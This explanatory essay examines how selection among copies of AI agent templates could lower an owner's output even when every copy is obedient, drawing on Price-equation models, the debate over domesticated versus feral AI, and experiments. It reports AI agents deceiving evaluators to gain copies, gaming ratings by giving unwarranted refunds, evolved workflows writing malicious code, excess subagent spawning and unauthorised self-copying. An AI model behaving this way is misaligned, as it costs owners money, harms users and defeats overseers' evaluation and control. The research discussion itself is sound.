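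An owner who trains on a model's output decides to use the data but doesn't decide which hidden traits come with it. A human reviewer who checks each new memory for accuracy would reject a false one, but might well approve a note that large jobs finish sooner in small pieces. Even if the note is true and useful, it would change how many copies the next coder starts.

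## How could obedient copies be selected for proliferation?

A note that leads the company to run more coders doesn't make any of them less obedient. The case for worrying about obedient agents depends on this gap between how a copy behaves and how many copies of its template start. It has four premises:

1. Obedience describes how a copy responds to its instructions.
2. The number of copies that start from a template depends on things outside any one copy, such as schedules, ratings, budgets and requests from other agents.
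3. Templates differ in ways that affect these things, and new copies inherit the differences.
4. Some of the differences that win a template more copies also make it less valuable to the owner.

The weak claim depends only on the premises about obedience, copying and inheritance. If they hold, the mix of templates will shift even though every copy behaves as it did before. The shift harms the owner only if the premise about value also holds, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

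An obedient coder can still waste the owner's money if it can't see the cost. A coder that splits a job into twelve pieces may see only that the job finished sooner, because the extra testing happens in another department after the coder has stopped. If the coder can see the cost, the waste is a failure of obedience, since the owner surely intends to keep costs down. A template can also be copied more often for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as being the default in a menu.

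### Three ways to gain copies

Suppose that for every 100 copies of the old coder running today, 100 will run tomorrow. Of tomorrow's 100, 60 run because the scheduler chooses the same template again, 30 because other agents' work creates a need for them, and 10 because nobody has switched them off. The old coder replaces itself exactly, so its fitness is 1. A new coder that gains ten extra copies per 100 by any of these routes has a fitness of 1.1.

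Schedulers, orchestrators and staff tend to reuse templates that did well on whatever they measure. Measuring useful work per dollar favours good templates, while measuring speed or customer ratings favours templates that are quick or pleasant to deal with, which may not be the same ones.

A template's work can also create demand for more copies of it. A research agent might end each report with three reasonable open questions, which lead to more research. A tester that reports every trivial fault gives the coders more to fix, and their fixes give the testers more to test, so each template increases demand for copies of the other. This can happen without anyone preferring either template, as long as a person or rule acts on their output. Mutant stem cells in the testis spread similarly, by producing slightly more stem cells while they do their normal job.

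Finally, a template can become more common because its copies run longer before anyone retires them. If a company starts 100 copies of each of two templates every day, and copies of the first run for one day while copies of the second run for three, it will have about 100 copies of the first running and 300 of the second. Copies might keep running because other programs depend on their output, or because nobody remembers who installed them. APC mutations in the colon seem to work like this, by making a stem cell less likely to leave its place.

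### The Price equation

The simple form of Price's equation that Yudkowsky used assumes that successors are identical to the copies they replace. The full equation drops this assumption. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the full equation by comparing each type's share of the population before and after selection.

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be template *i*'s share of all copies, *w<sub>i</sub>* its fitness, and *z<sub>i</sub>* any trait we can measure. The average fitness is *w̄*. After one cycle the template's share is *x<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>*/*w̄*, so a template with above-average fitness gains. If its successors also differ from their predecessors by Δ*z<sub>i</sub>*, the trait's new average is

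$$\bar{z}_{\text{new}} = \sum_i x_i \frac{w_i}{\bar{w}} (z_i + \Delta z_i)$$

Subtracting the old average leaves two terms:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance measures selection. It is positive if templates with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Dividing by *w̄* makes the selection term depend only on relative success, so doubling every template's number of copies doesn't change it.

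The other term measures transmission, the average change between a copy and its successors, and gives more weight to templates with more successors. In biology it mostly covers mutation, while for an owner's agents it covers edits, retraining and saved memories.

If the trait is obedience and every copy is obedient, *z* is 1 for all of them, so the selection term is zero. The transmission term is also zero if their successors are obedient. A chart of obedience would then stay at 100% however the mix of copies changed.

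The trait can also be the value of a copy's work to the owner. If the most-copied templates do less valuable work than the others, the covariance is negative and the average value falls, even while the same fleet's obedience chart stays flat.

### Two invented templates

To see how large the effect could be, suppose there are two imaginary templates, A and B, which both finish every task. The company has 1,000 slots, and each slot runs one copy per cycle. A slot running A is worth 10 units to the company, and a slot running B is worth 8, because B splits its jobs so finely that the testers lose time. Each cycle, the number of B copies grows by 10% while the number of A copies stays the same, and the company then scales both back to fit the 1,000 slots. B starts with 10 slots, or 1%.

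In the first cycle, the selection term for value is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99 \times (1.1 - 1.0) \times (8 - 10)}{1.001} \approx -0.002$$

This is a loss of about 2 units out of 9,980 across all 1,000 slots. The loss per cycle peaks at roughly 48 units, when the two templates have about equal shares. The table compares this rule with one in which copying follows value, so that B's factor is 0.8.

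| Cycle | B's share (factor 1.1) | Total output | B's share (factor 0.8) | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9,980 | 1% | 9,980 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 9,949 | 0.1% | 9,998 |
| 25 | 9.9% | 9,803 | almost 0% | 10,000 |
| 48 | about 50% | 9,010 | almost 0% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 8,014 | almost 0% | 10,000 |

Under the value rule, B's expected share drops below one slot by cycle 11. The templates and the behaviour of every copy are the same under both rules, but the company loses a fifth of its output under one and nothing under the other. The loss therefore depends on whether copying tracks value to the principal.

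The company doesn't have to track value perfectly to keep out bad templates, but imperfect tracking is less reliable against slightly bad ones. Suppose that fine splitting still wins B its extra 10%, but the company also adjusts each template's copies in proportion to their value. B's factor is then 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so B still disappears. A template worth 9.5 units would have a factor of 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 and would spread. The break-even point is a loss of about 9% in value.

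The company can also intervene in transmission. Suppose B has half the slots and a reviewer replaces one in ten of B's new copies with a copy of A. In that cycle, selection lowers the average value of a slot by 0.048 units, but the replacements raise it by 0.105, so the average rises even though B still has the copying advantage.

### When AI systems design their successors

A and B never change, whereas Harris's model covers programs that design their own successors. The programs form an endlessly branching tree, and each one has a fixed probability of producing each possible successor. People can't control these probabilities, but they do control how much computing power each program's descendants get, which the model calls fitness.

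The model is very simple, as Harris says. In it, programs never return to an earlier design, and they can't merge, share code, communicate, or change their strategy in response to one another or to people.

Fitness can fall to zero in such a process, for example if each program designs a slightly worse successor. Biological mutations are usually small, so offspring stay close to a design that worked, but a program can redesign everything at once.

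A program's long-run success therefore depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants' total number grows per generation. Suppose one program doubles its numbers once and its descendants then only replace themselves, while another program's lineage grows by 20% in every generation. The second lineage is larger by the fourth generation, because 1.2<sup>4</sup> is about 2.07.

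Harris proves that fitness climbs to its highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes more copies of itself. Nearly all programs then end up close to the maximum. If every program has only a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can go up and down forever. Without an upper limit, large numbers of unfit programs can keep reappearing even with locking.

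The software company does something close to locking whenever it keeps a template on file and starts unchanged copies from it. People usually save old versions to protect against bad changes. In Harris's model, saving them also lets selection push copying success to its limit. Whether that's good for the owner depends on what gets an agent copied.

He shows that the expected benefit to people settles at the level found at maximum fitness, as long as benefit has limits and doesn't jump as fitness changes. With templates A and B, that level would be 10 units per slot under the value rule and 8 under the other rule. The guarantee also fails if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, since even a tiny remaining share of bad programs can then do too much harm.

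In another version of the model, evaluators decide how much computing power a program's descendants receive, and programs can deceive them. Total fitness is the sum of a part from real capability, *f<sub>C</sub>*, and a part from deception, *f<sub>D</sub>*:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

Programs inherit the two parts of fitness, capability and deception, independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both parts rise to their maximum. Suppose capability can contribute up to 1.0 and deception up to 0.2. A program with 1.0 and 0.1 has a total fitness of 1.1, so a program with 1.0 and 0.2 will outcompete it despite being no more useful.

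The proof doesn't depend on the extra part coming from deception. Anything that evaluators reward and the owner doesn't value, such as a confident tone or a very quick first draft, would have the same effect. The result is therefore relevant to obedient copies, which might not deceive anyone.

Assuming that the parts are independent may make the outcome look better than it would be. Deception doesn't reduce capability in this model, so people still get the most capable programs. If an agent had to divide a fixed number of steps between doing the work and presenting it, and evaluators gave more credit for presentation, selection could reduce the amount of real work.

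Harris tentatively recommends using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs reproduce, which would remove the pressure to deceive people. He accepts that programs could still evolve to exploit the tests. This advice could easily backfire for the company with template B, because the number of code pieces finished per day is an objective measure and B would score well on it.

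### Does an owner breed its agents?

Harris assumes that people control which programs reproduce. Several researchers disagree about how much safety that control provides. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. He expected competition between companies and between countries to favour selfish, deceptive and power-seeking AIs.

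In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and people have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Dogs that attack people often leave no more offspring because their owners kill them or stop them from mating.

The philosophers call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry wrote, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

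Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carelessness. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Boudry and Friederich note that Hendrycks accepts that competition can make a technology safer. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand.

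The best argument against the premise about value is that an owner who pays for every copy has an obvious reason to keep the useful templates and drop the rest. We should therefore expect a template like B to have a factor of 0.8, not 1.1.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a particular trait, from unconscious selection, in which people favour some animals over others without a result in mind. The distinction matters little to Boudry and Friederich, who want to know whether AIs will become selfish, but it matters more to the software company. The company may choose its templates carefully and still ignore the copies that other agents request or that nobody switches off.

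B's spread would be a case of unconscious selection. Its copies wouldn't be selfish, and they wouldn't be feral, because the company could stop them at any time. The company would still lose a fifth of its output.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Their main examples are fighting dogs and military AI, which are dangerous because they have the traits their breeders wanted. Their potato example is closer to B. Breeders who knew nothing about genes sometimes reactivated a dormant one and ended up with a poisonous crop.

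In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make almost the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They are much less confident that breeding will remain safe.

One of their reasons, as summarised by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, is that farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for stronger play without making them harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that ability always weakens control, but it's less reassuring about agents, because a chess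 program doesn't hand out work or start other programs.

Müller and his co-authors also object that the domestication argument assumes a central breeder. Many users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify openly available AI models. They think this is more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. Thousands of them made their own choices, often unconsciously, and their different preferences produced many different breeds. He thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AIs will develop the same bad trait.

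A single company may have much less variety, because thousands of its agents can depend on the same dashboard. If the dashboard's main metric rewards the wrong thing, it does so for all of them. But the owner can correct one metric far more easily than anyone could have changed the habits of every medieval farmer.

The two sides agree that people can select for harmful traits. Müller and colleagues point out that a developer may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement. Boudry accepts this but blames the harm on human aims such as profit, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. That explanation fits cases where the people who select a trait gain from it while others suffer. The company that copies B harms itself, so its aims don't explain the harm, but a bad measure of value could.

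In July 2026 Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal as the original article. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the article's claim about how close it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their "phenotypic" features, meaning how they behave rather than how they work inside. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

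Tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a template fails badly once in every 100,000 jobs. A test of 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the template's copies then do a million jobs a month, the owner should expect about ten such failures in that time.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always worked this way, though he concedes that it carries some risk. Even a million tests of B's code might reveal no fault.

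Boudry counts a moth's misleading wing pattern as deception because it affects which genes spread. He says that, unlike the moth's pattern, a language model's success at fooling people while in use doesn't affect whether it is copied in future. This is a sensible test, but some fleets might meet it. If a company starts more copies of the templates whose reports receive the best ratings, copying depends partly on how convincing the reports are.

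Boudry also cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that many AI systems are loose collections of models, started for brief tasks, with no lasting unified agent. That is a reason not to attribute lasting drives to them, but it doesn't prevent selection among templates, which remain on file after the tasks end.

Boudry and Friederich argue that a truly Darwinian account of deception also requires deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response from the designers, and they saw no good reason to expect that. Harris has since shown how deception could build up even when people fully control reproduction. But his model leaves out the response Boudry and Friederich rely on, in which people notice the change and alter what they reward. His result therefore describes what happens if nobody reacts, and it is still disputed whether designers would react in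 time.

Each side has conceded a good deal. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced and competed without supervision could be a grave danger. Boudry now thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves. Müller and colleagues say models have already copied themselves without authorisation, but concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

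The debate is mainly about AIs that might escape human control, and much less about fleets that their owners fully control but measure badly. The argument about obedient copies only requires such a fleet.

### When does the shift keep going?

If successors are exactly like their predecessors, and fitness itself takes the place of *z*, the Price equation becomes a version of a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930:

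$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

Average fitness rises until the templates no longer differ in fitness. With templates A and B, it rises from 1.001 to nearly 1.1 and then levels off, and output levels off at about 8,000 units.

A runaway shift requires a supply of new templates, each copied more often than the last but producing less. Suppose each new template starts with 1% of the slots, has a 10% copying advantage over the previous one, and lowers output per slot by another 20%. Five takeovers would reduce the output of 1,000 slots from 10,000 units to about 3,300, and ten would reduce it to about 1,100. If each takeover took roughly 100 cycles, at one cycle a day, the first five would take about 16 months.

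Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask whether an AI system can "become a lineage." They suggest that regulators check five properties: whether the system can start new instances, whether changes persist, whether it has ways to produce new variants, what pressures select among them, and what access it has to outside tools and resources.

The software company's agents already form lineages. Whether the shift among them can continue depends mainly on how freely the owner lets them edit memories, skills and instructions.

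A fleet can also become ruinous without any new variants if nothing limits its size. Suppose the company removes the cap of 1,000 slots and each copy costs 9 units to run. Each copy of A then earns 1 unit and each copy of B loses 1. B outnumbers A after 49 cycles, and from then on the fleet loses money. After 100 cycles the fleet would include about 138,000 copies of B and lose almost 137,000 units per cycle, though in practice the company would run out of money or computers long before then. This is runaway spending more than runaway selection, since the mix hardly changes once B has almost all the copies.

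Efforts to remove bad templates can affect which ones survive. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape from that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Obedient copies could show a mild version of this without trying to escape.

Suppose the company has 1,000 wasteful versions of its templates, and its audits can't recognise ten of them. Each audit removes 90% of the ones it can recognise. After three audits, about one recognisable version is left, along with the other ten. The company is far better off with 11 wasteful versions than with 1,000. But if new versions descend from the survivors, most of the new wasteful ones may be hard to recognise too.

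Boudry doubts that even feral AIs would cause a catastrophe. Parasites rarely wipe out their host species, and decades of competition between computer viruses and security software have produced no permanent winner. This is less reassuring for one owner than for humanity as a whole, because parasites do kill individual hosts, and one company is more like an individual than a species.

A company that watches the value of its output would probably stop template B, because output is 1% below its starting level by cycle 20, when B has only about 6% of the slots. Smaller losses are harder to catch. Suppose the company investigates only if output falls by at least 1% from one quarter to the next, and each quarter a new template takes over and lowers output by 0.9%. The company would never investigate, but after 50 takeovers it would have lost more than a third of its output.

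## What has been observed in AI systems, and does selection explain it?

Template B is invented, but parts of it have happened. AI agents have started far more subagents than a job needed, researchers have bred coding agents from a single ancestor, and agents that learn from their own work have become less safe. None of this is necessarily evidence of selection among copies, because a fleet can grow too large or get worse for other reasons.

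One possible reason is a badly specified reward. A developer trains an agent to raise some number, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the developer didn't want. An orchestrator that earns credit for every subagent it starts will probably start too many, even if it is the company's only orchestrator.

Human organisations also grow beyond what their work requires. C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian, argued in the 1950s that officials want subordinates and make work for one another, so an office can expand even while its real work shrinks. In the economist William Niskanen's 1971 model, the head of a government bureau tries to get the largest possible budget, and often succeeds because the politicians who fund it don't know what its work costs.

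*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies research on the growth of firms to AI agents. It suggests comparing designs that differ by one agent to see whether the extra agent's benefit exceeds its cost. The comparison can show that a fleet is too big, but not how it got that way.

A more specific sign of selection is that some templates' share of the copies rises and others' falls, even if each template behaves exactly as before.

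### Too many subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a case of excess copying. A lead agent plans how to answer a user's question, starts subagents that search in parallel, and decides whether to start more after they report back. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Agents also searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist and distracted one another with too many updates.

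The engineers dealt with this mainly by rewriting the prompts. The new rules called for one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Anthropic says agents struggle to judge how much effort a task needs. It describes too much effort on simple queries as a common failure in the early versions but doesn't say how common.

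Selection is a poor explanation here. The simplest explanation for the 50 subagents is that nobody had told the lead agent when a few would be enough, and the engineers could correct the behaviour by changing the instructions. The post doesn't describe any rival lead agents that started fewer subagents and lost ground, and it doesn't trace the problem to a reward, although the excessive updates resemble Parkinson's officials making work for one another.

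Rewards matter more in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot trained an orchestrator, which can direct up to 100 subagents according to Kimi's launch post, by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists Kimi K2.5 as the only public industrial example in its collection that explicitly discloses training the orchestrator this way.

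Moonshot had to prevent two opposite mistakes. An orchestrator can fall into doing everything itself, so the reward included a payment for starting subagents. But that payment gives it a reason to start many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The complete reward was

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

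Here *r*<sub>parallel</sub> rewards starting subagents, *r*<sub>finish</sub> rewards the share of subtasks that subagents finish, and *r*<sub>perf</sub> rewards a good result on the whole task. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> fall to zero during training, so only *r*<sub>perf</sub> counts by the end.

The reward for subagents is risky because it can favor a plan that fails more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sensible plan uses five subagents and succeeds 80% of the time, while a padded plan uses 100 and succeeds 40% of the time. If the orchestrator gets 1 point for success and 0.005 for each subagent, the padded plan averages 0.9 points and the sensible one 0.825.

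A second bonus adds 0.2 points multiplied by the share of subtasks finished. If the sensible plan finishes all of its subtasks and the padded plan finishes a tenth, the sensible plan scores 1.025 and the padded plan 0.92. But an orchestrator could hand out 100 trivial subtasks that all finish, which would raise the padded plan's score to 1.1. Reducing both bonuses to zero also removes this loophole.

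Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group:

$$C = \sum_t \big(a_t + \max_i b_{t,i}\big)$$

*C* is the number of critical steps, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t* of the job, and *b<sub>t,i</sub>* is the number its *i*-th subagent takes in that stage. This measure removes the reward for false parallelism but doesn't penalise it, although the *Orchestration Traces* survey says it does. If an orchestrator takes one step and then starts five subagents that take 20 steps each, *C* is 21. With 100 such subagents, the total number of steps rises from 101 to 2,001, so an owner who pays for every step would pay more, but *C* is still 21.

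Moonshot describes the reward without giving a rate or an example of spurious parallelism, so the designers may have observed it or only anticipated it. Either way, selection among copies wouldn't be the cause. Moonshot kept the subagents' weights fixed and trained only the orchestrator, so no subagent could pass on an improvement.

Reinforcement learning resembles selection in one respect. If training multiplies the probability of each strategy by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the calculation is the same as the one for templates A and B. But the strategies that spread are inside a single orchestrator. Moonshot could correct a padded strategy by changing the reward and training further, whereas a company with fixed templates would have to change which templates it starts.

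Niskanen's model of the budget-seeking manager fits this orchestrator better than it fits the one at Anthropic, because early in training this orchestrator received more reward for having more subagents. In this case, explaining its behavior by budget-seeking is the same as explaining it by a badly specified reward.

### When more agents help

A large number of subagents isn't necessarily a sign of waste. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. In one kind, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without checking them. The other three used an orchestrator, discussion among equals, or both.

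The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts and matched the maximum total number of steps, so a team had to divide among its agents roughly as many steps as a single agent could use. The table compares the teams' average success rates with a single agent's.

| Task | Change with a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
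| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, where different agents could look at different kinds of evidence at once, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with an orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative increase of 81%. In the planning task, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and independent agents succeeded 17% of the time, a relative decrease of 70%.

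In one planning example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. This resembles the needless work Parkinson described in bureaucracies, but the researchers had imposed the team, and no agent had tried to acquire subordinates.

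Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rule of thumb, because the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance when Kim and colleagues tested it on data left out of the fit. The model was better at choosing between arrangements of agents, picking the best one in 87% of held-out cases. The software-fixing results also come from only 20 tasks per combination.

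The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and teams with an orchestrator 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The rate of failed tasks, which the study measured directly, rose only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

Anthropic found a much larger benefit on its own research tasks, where a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But it didn't report limiting both to the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Its single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so some of the team's advantage probably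 came from using more tokens.

The number of agents running at once is a poor measure of how useful they are. In *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at a time, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as the team grew, so a company that looked only at the cost per agent could add agents and think it was saving money.

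These findings suggest how selection for larger teams could begin. If an owner keeps whichever orchestrator gets the most right answers and ignores the cost, the owner will favour orchestrators that start more agents wherever more agents help a little. None of these comparisons tracked which orchestrator the owner chose next, so they don't show that this happens.

### Breeding coding agents

Researchers have deliberately selected among agent templates and kept good records. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple coding agent and let it rewrite its own code. The original Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Their version tests each change instead.

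In every round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The child then attempts ten coding tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The strongest agents get a larger test. Children that can no longer edit code don't enter the archive, but all the others do, even if they score worse than their parents.

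This meets Lewontin's conditions because the agents' code differs, children inherit most of their parents' code, and some agents have more children than others. The language model stays the same, so the inherited differences are in the agents' tools and ways of working.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of the rule would be

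$$\text{chance of selection} \propto \frac{\text{score}}{1 + \text{number of children}}$$

Under this version, an agent that scores 20% and has no children is four times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 50% and has nine. The rule makes agents with many children less likely to be chosen, but it doesn't hold back their lineages, because each new child starts with no children of its own. In one run, a single successful agent, number 24, had many descendants.

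After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents in these runs used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gains matter more here than the final scores.

Two comparisons help to show where the gains came from. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in coding couldn't lead to better self-modification, and progress soon slowed. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. Changes still passed from parent to child, but the system could no longer choose among many ancestors. It did worse, which is good evidence that selection contributed to the gains. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored below their own parents,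 so a system that kept only the current leader would have discarded them.

A badly specified reward could still explain some of the gains if the agents had only learned the quirks of a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues checked this by testing each winner on the other benchmark. The agent bred on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent bred on Polyglot. The Polyglot winner kept much less of its advantage, scoring only 24.5% on SWE-bench. But with a newer model, the SWE-bench winner scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model. Much of the SWE-bench winner's improvement therefore carried over to another benchmark and another model.

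The researchers found no harmful or malicious behaviour in these agents, but they warn that selection on a benchmark that leaves out safety could make misalignment worse from one generation to the next.

Their method already has a successor that selects for longer-term success. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by a measure of a whole clade (an ancestor and all its descendants). This is close to Harris's idea that a program's long-run success depends on its lineage and not only on its own score.

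In another experiment, selection improved one thing while damaging another. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used a program called AFlow to search for better ways of organising a coding agent's work. AFlow started with a workflow that generated a single answer, then tried variants over 20 rounds, using their coding results to guide the search. The researchers kept the best performer.

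They then gave the original and winning workflows requests for harmful code. The original refused 36.3% of these requests and the winner only 5.6%. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow had a harmless-looking design that made three independent attempts and used another step to choose the final answer. That step sometimes chose detailed, working malicious code over a harmless imitation.

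This is the closest of these cases to the mutant stem cells in the testis, because the feature that helped the workflow get selected also caused harm that the selection process didn't measure. Selection and a badly specified reward both help explain the harm, since the reward covered coding but not safety, and the search spread the variant that scored best on that reward. This case involves one optimised workflow on one base model, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

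The winner also made three attempts at each task where the original made one. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar change, trying a task several times and asking another model to pick the best attempt. In both experiments, selection for better results favoured designs that do more work per task. The extra work may well be worthwhile, and three attempts are far from runaway growth. But a benchmark that counts only solved tasks doesn't penalize extra attempts, so a search can keep adding attempts that help slightly and use a lot of computation.

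### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent can also change without any competition between templates. Shao and colleagues used "misevolution" for several kinds of harmful change in agents that update themselves, but most of their experiments followed one agent or compared it before and after. The experiments are therefore evidence about what agents pass on more than about selection.

In one test, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. It refused 99.4% of requests for risky code before it had these notes, and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of requests made with the notes, the agent didn't refuse but also didn't produce working harmful code.

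The size of the effect is surprising because the notes came from ordinary software work. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%, so relying too much on past experience seems to be part of the cause. But the comparison agent had no notes, and a test with the same amount of unrelated text would help separate the effect of the strategies from the effect of a longer prompt.

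Another experiment simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

A badly specified reward explains this better than selection does. The rating measured the customer's satisfaction but not the cost to the business. A single agent learned to give refunds for good ratings, and a template that gave more refunds didn't have to outcompete a more careful one. This also isn't a case of obedient copies failing together, because an agent that gives away the owner's money for ratings no longer follows its instructions as the owner intends.

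The researchers also tested seven leading models on 40 cases with memories written by hand. Several chose the action that had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, none did so. This shows that inherited notes can strongly affect what models do, but not how often real agents would write such notes themselves.

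Changes to a model's weights had a more gradual effect. Over 200 steps of training on problems that a model had set for itself, its safety score drifted downwards. A round of safety training afterwards raised one such model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Here too, one model changed over time, and the researchers didn't measure whether less safe versions produced more copies.

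Inherited changes can also benefit the owner. Anthropic built an agent that tested a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. As in the refund case, one agent's experience changed what others did, but here the measure of success was much closer to what the owner wanted.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) separates change within one agent from change that spreads between agents. In the first kind, an agent breaks a rule, gets a high reward and becomes more likely to break it again. In the second, agents imitate the successful rule-breaking of others. In its experiments with open and closed models, initially aligned agents moved towards unaligned behaviour, and current alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

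Imitation brings these experiments closer to selection, since some behaviours spread more than others. But an imitated behaviour, like a shortcut saved in a shared memory, can reach every running agent without any template gaining copies, so a search for templates that have multiplied would miss the problem.

### How to tell selection from its rivals

To find out whether selection is at work, an owner has to separate a change in which templates run from a change in what each template does. Suppose the software company has several orchestrator templates. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the share of jobs that goes to template *i*, and *n<sub>i</sub>* the number of subagents it starts per job. The average number of subagents per job is the sum of *x<sub>i</sub>n<sub>i</sub>*, and its change from one period to the next is

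$$\Delta\bar{n} = \sum_i n_i\,\Delta x_i + \sum_i x_i^{\text{new}}\,\Delta n_i$$

The first sum measures the changing mix and the second measures changing behaviour, much as the Price equation separates selection from transmission.

Suppose that in January a cautious template handles 90% of jobs and starts four subagents for each, while an eager one handles 10% and starts twelve. The average is 4.8 subagents per job. By June it has risen to 7.2. The eager template may now handle 40% of jobs, with neither template changed. Or the mix may be the same, but retraining has made both templates start 50% more subagents. The bill for subagents would look the same in both cases, but only the first could be selection among these templates.

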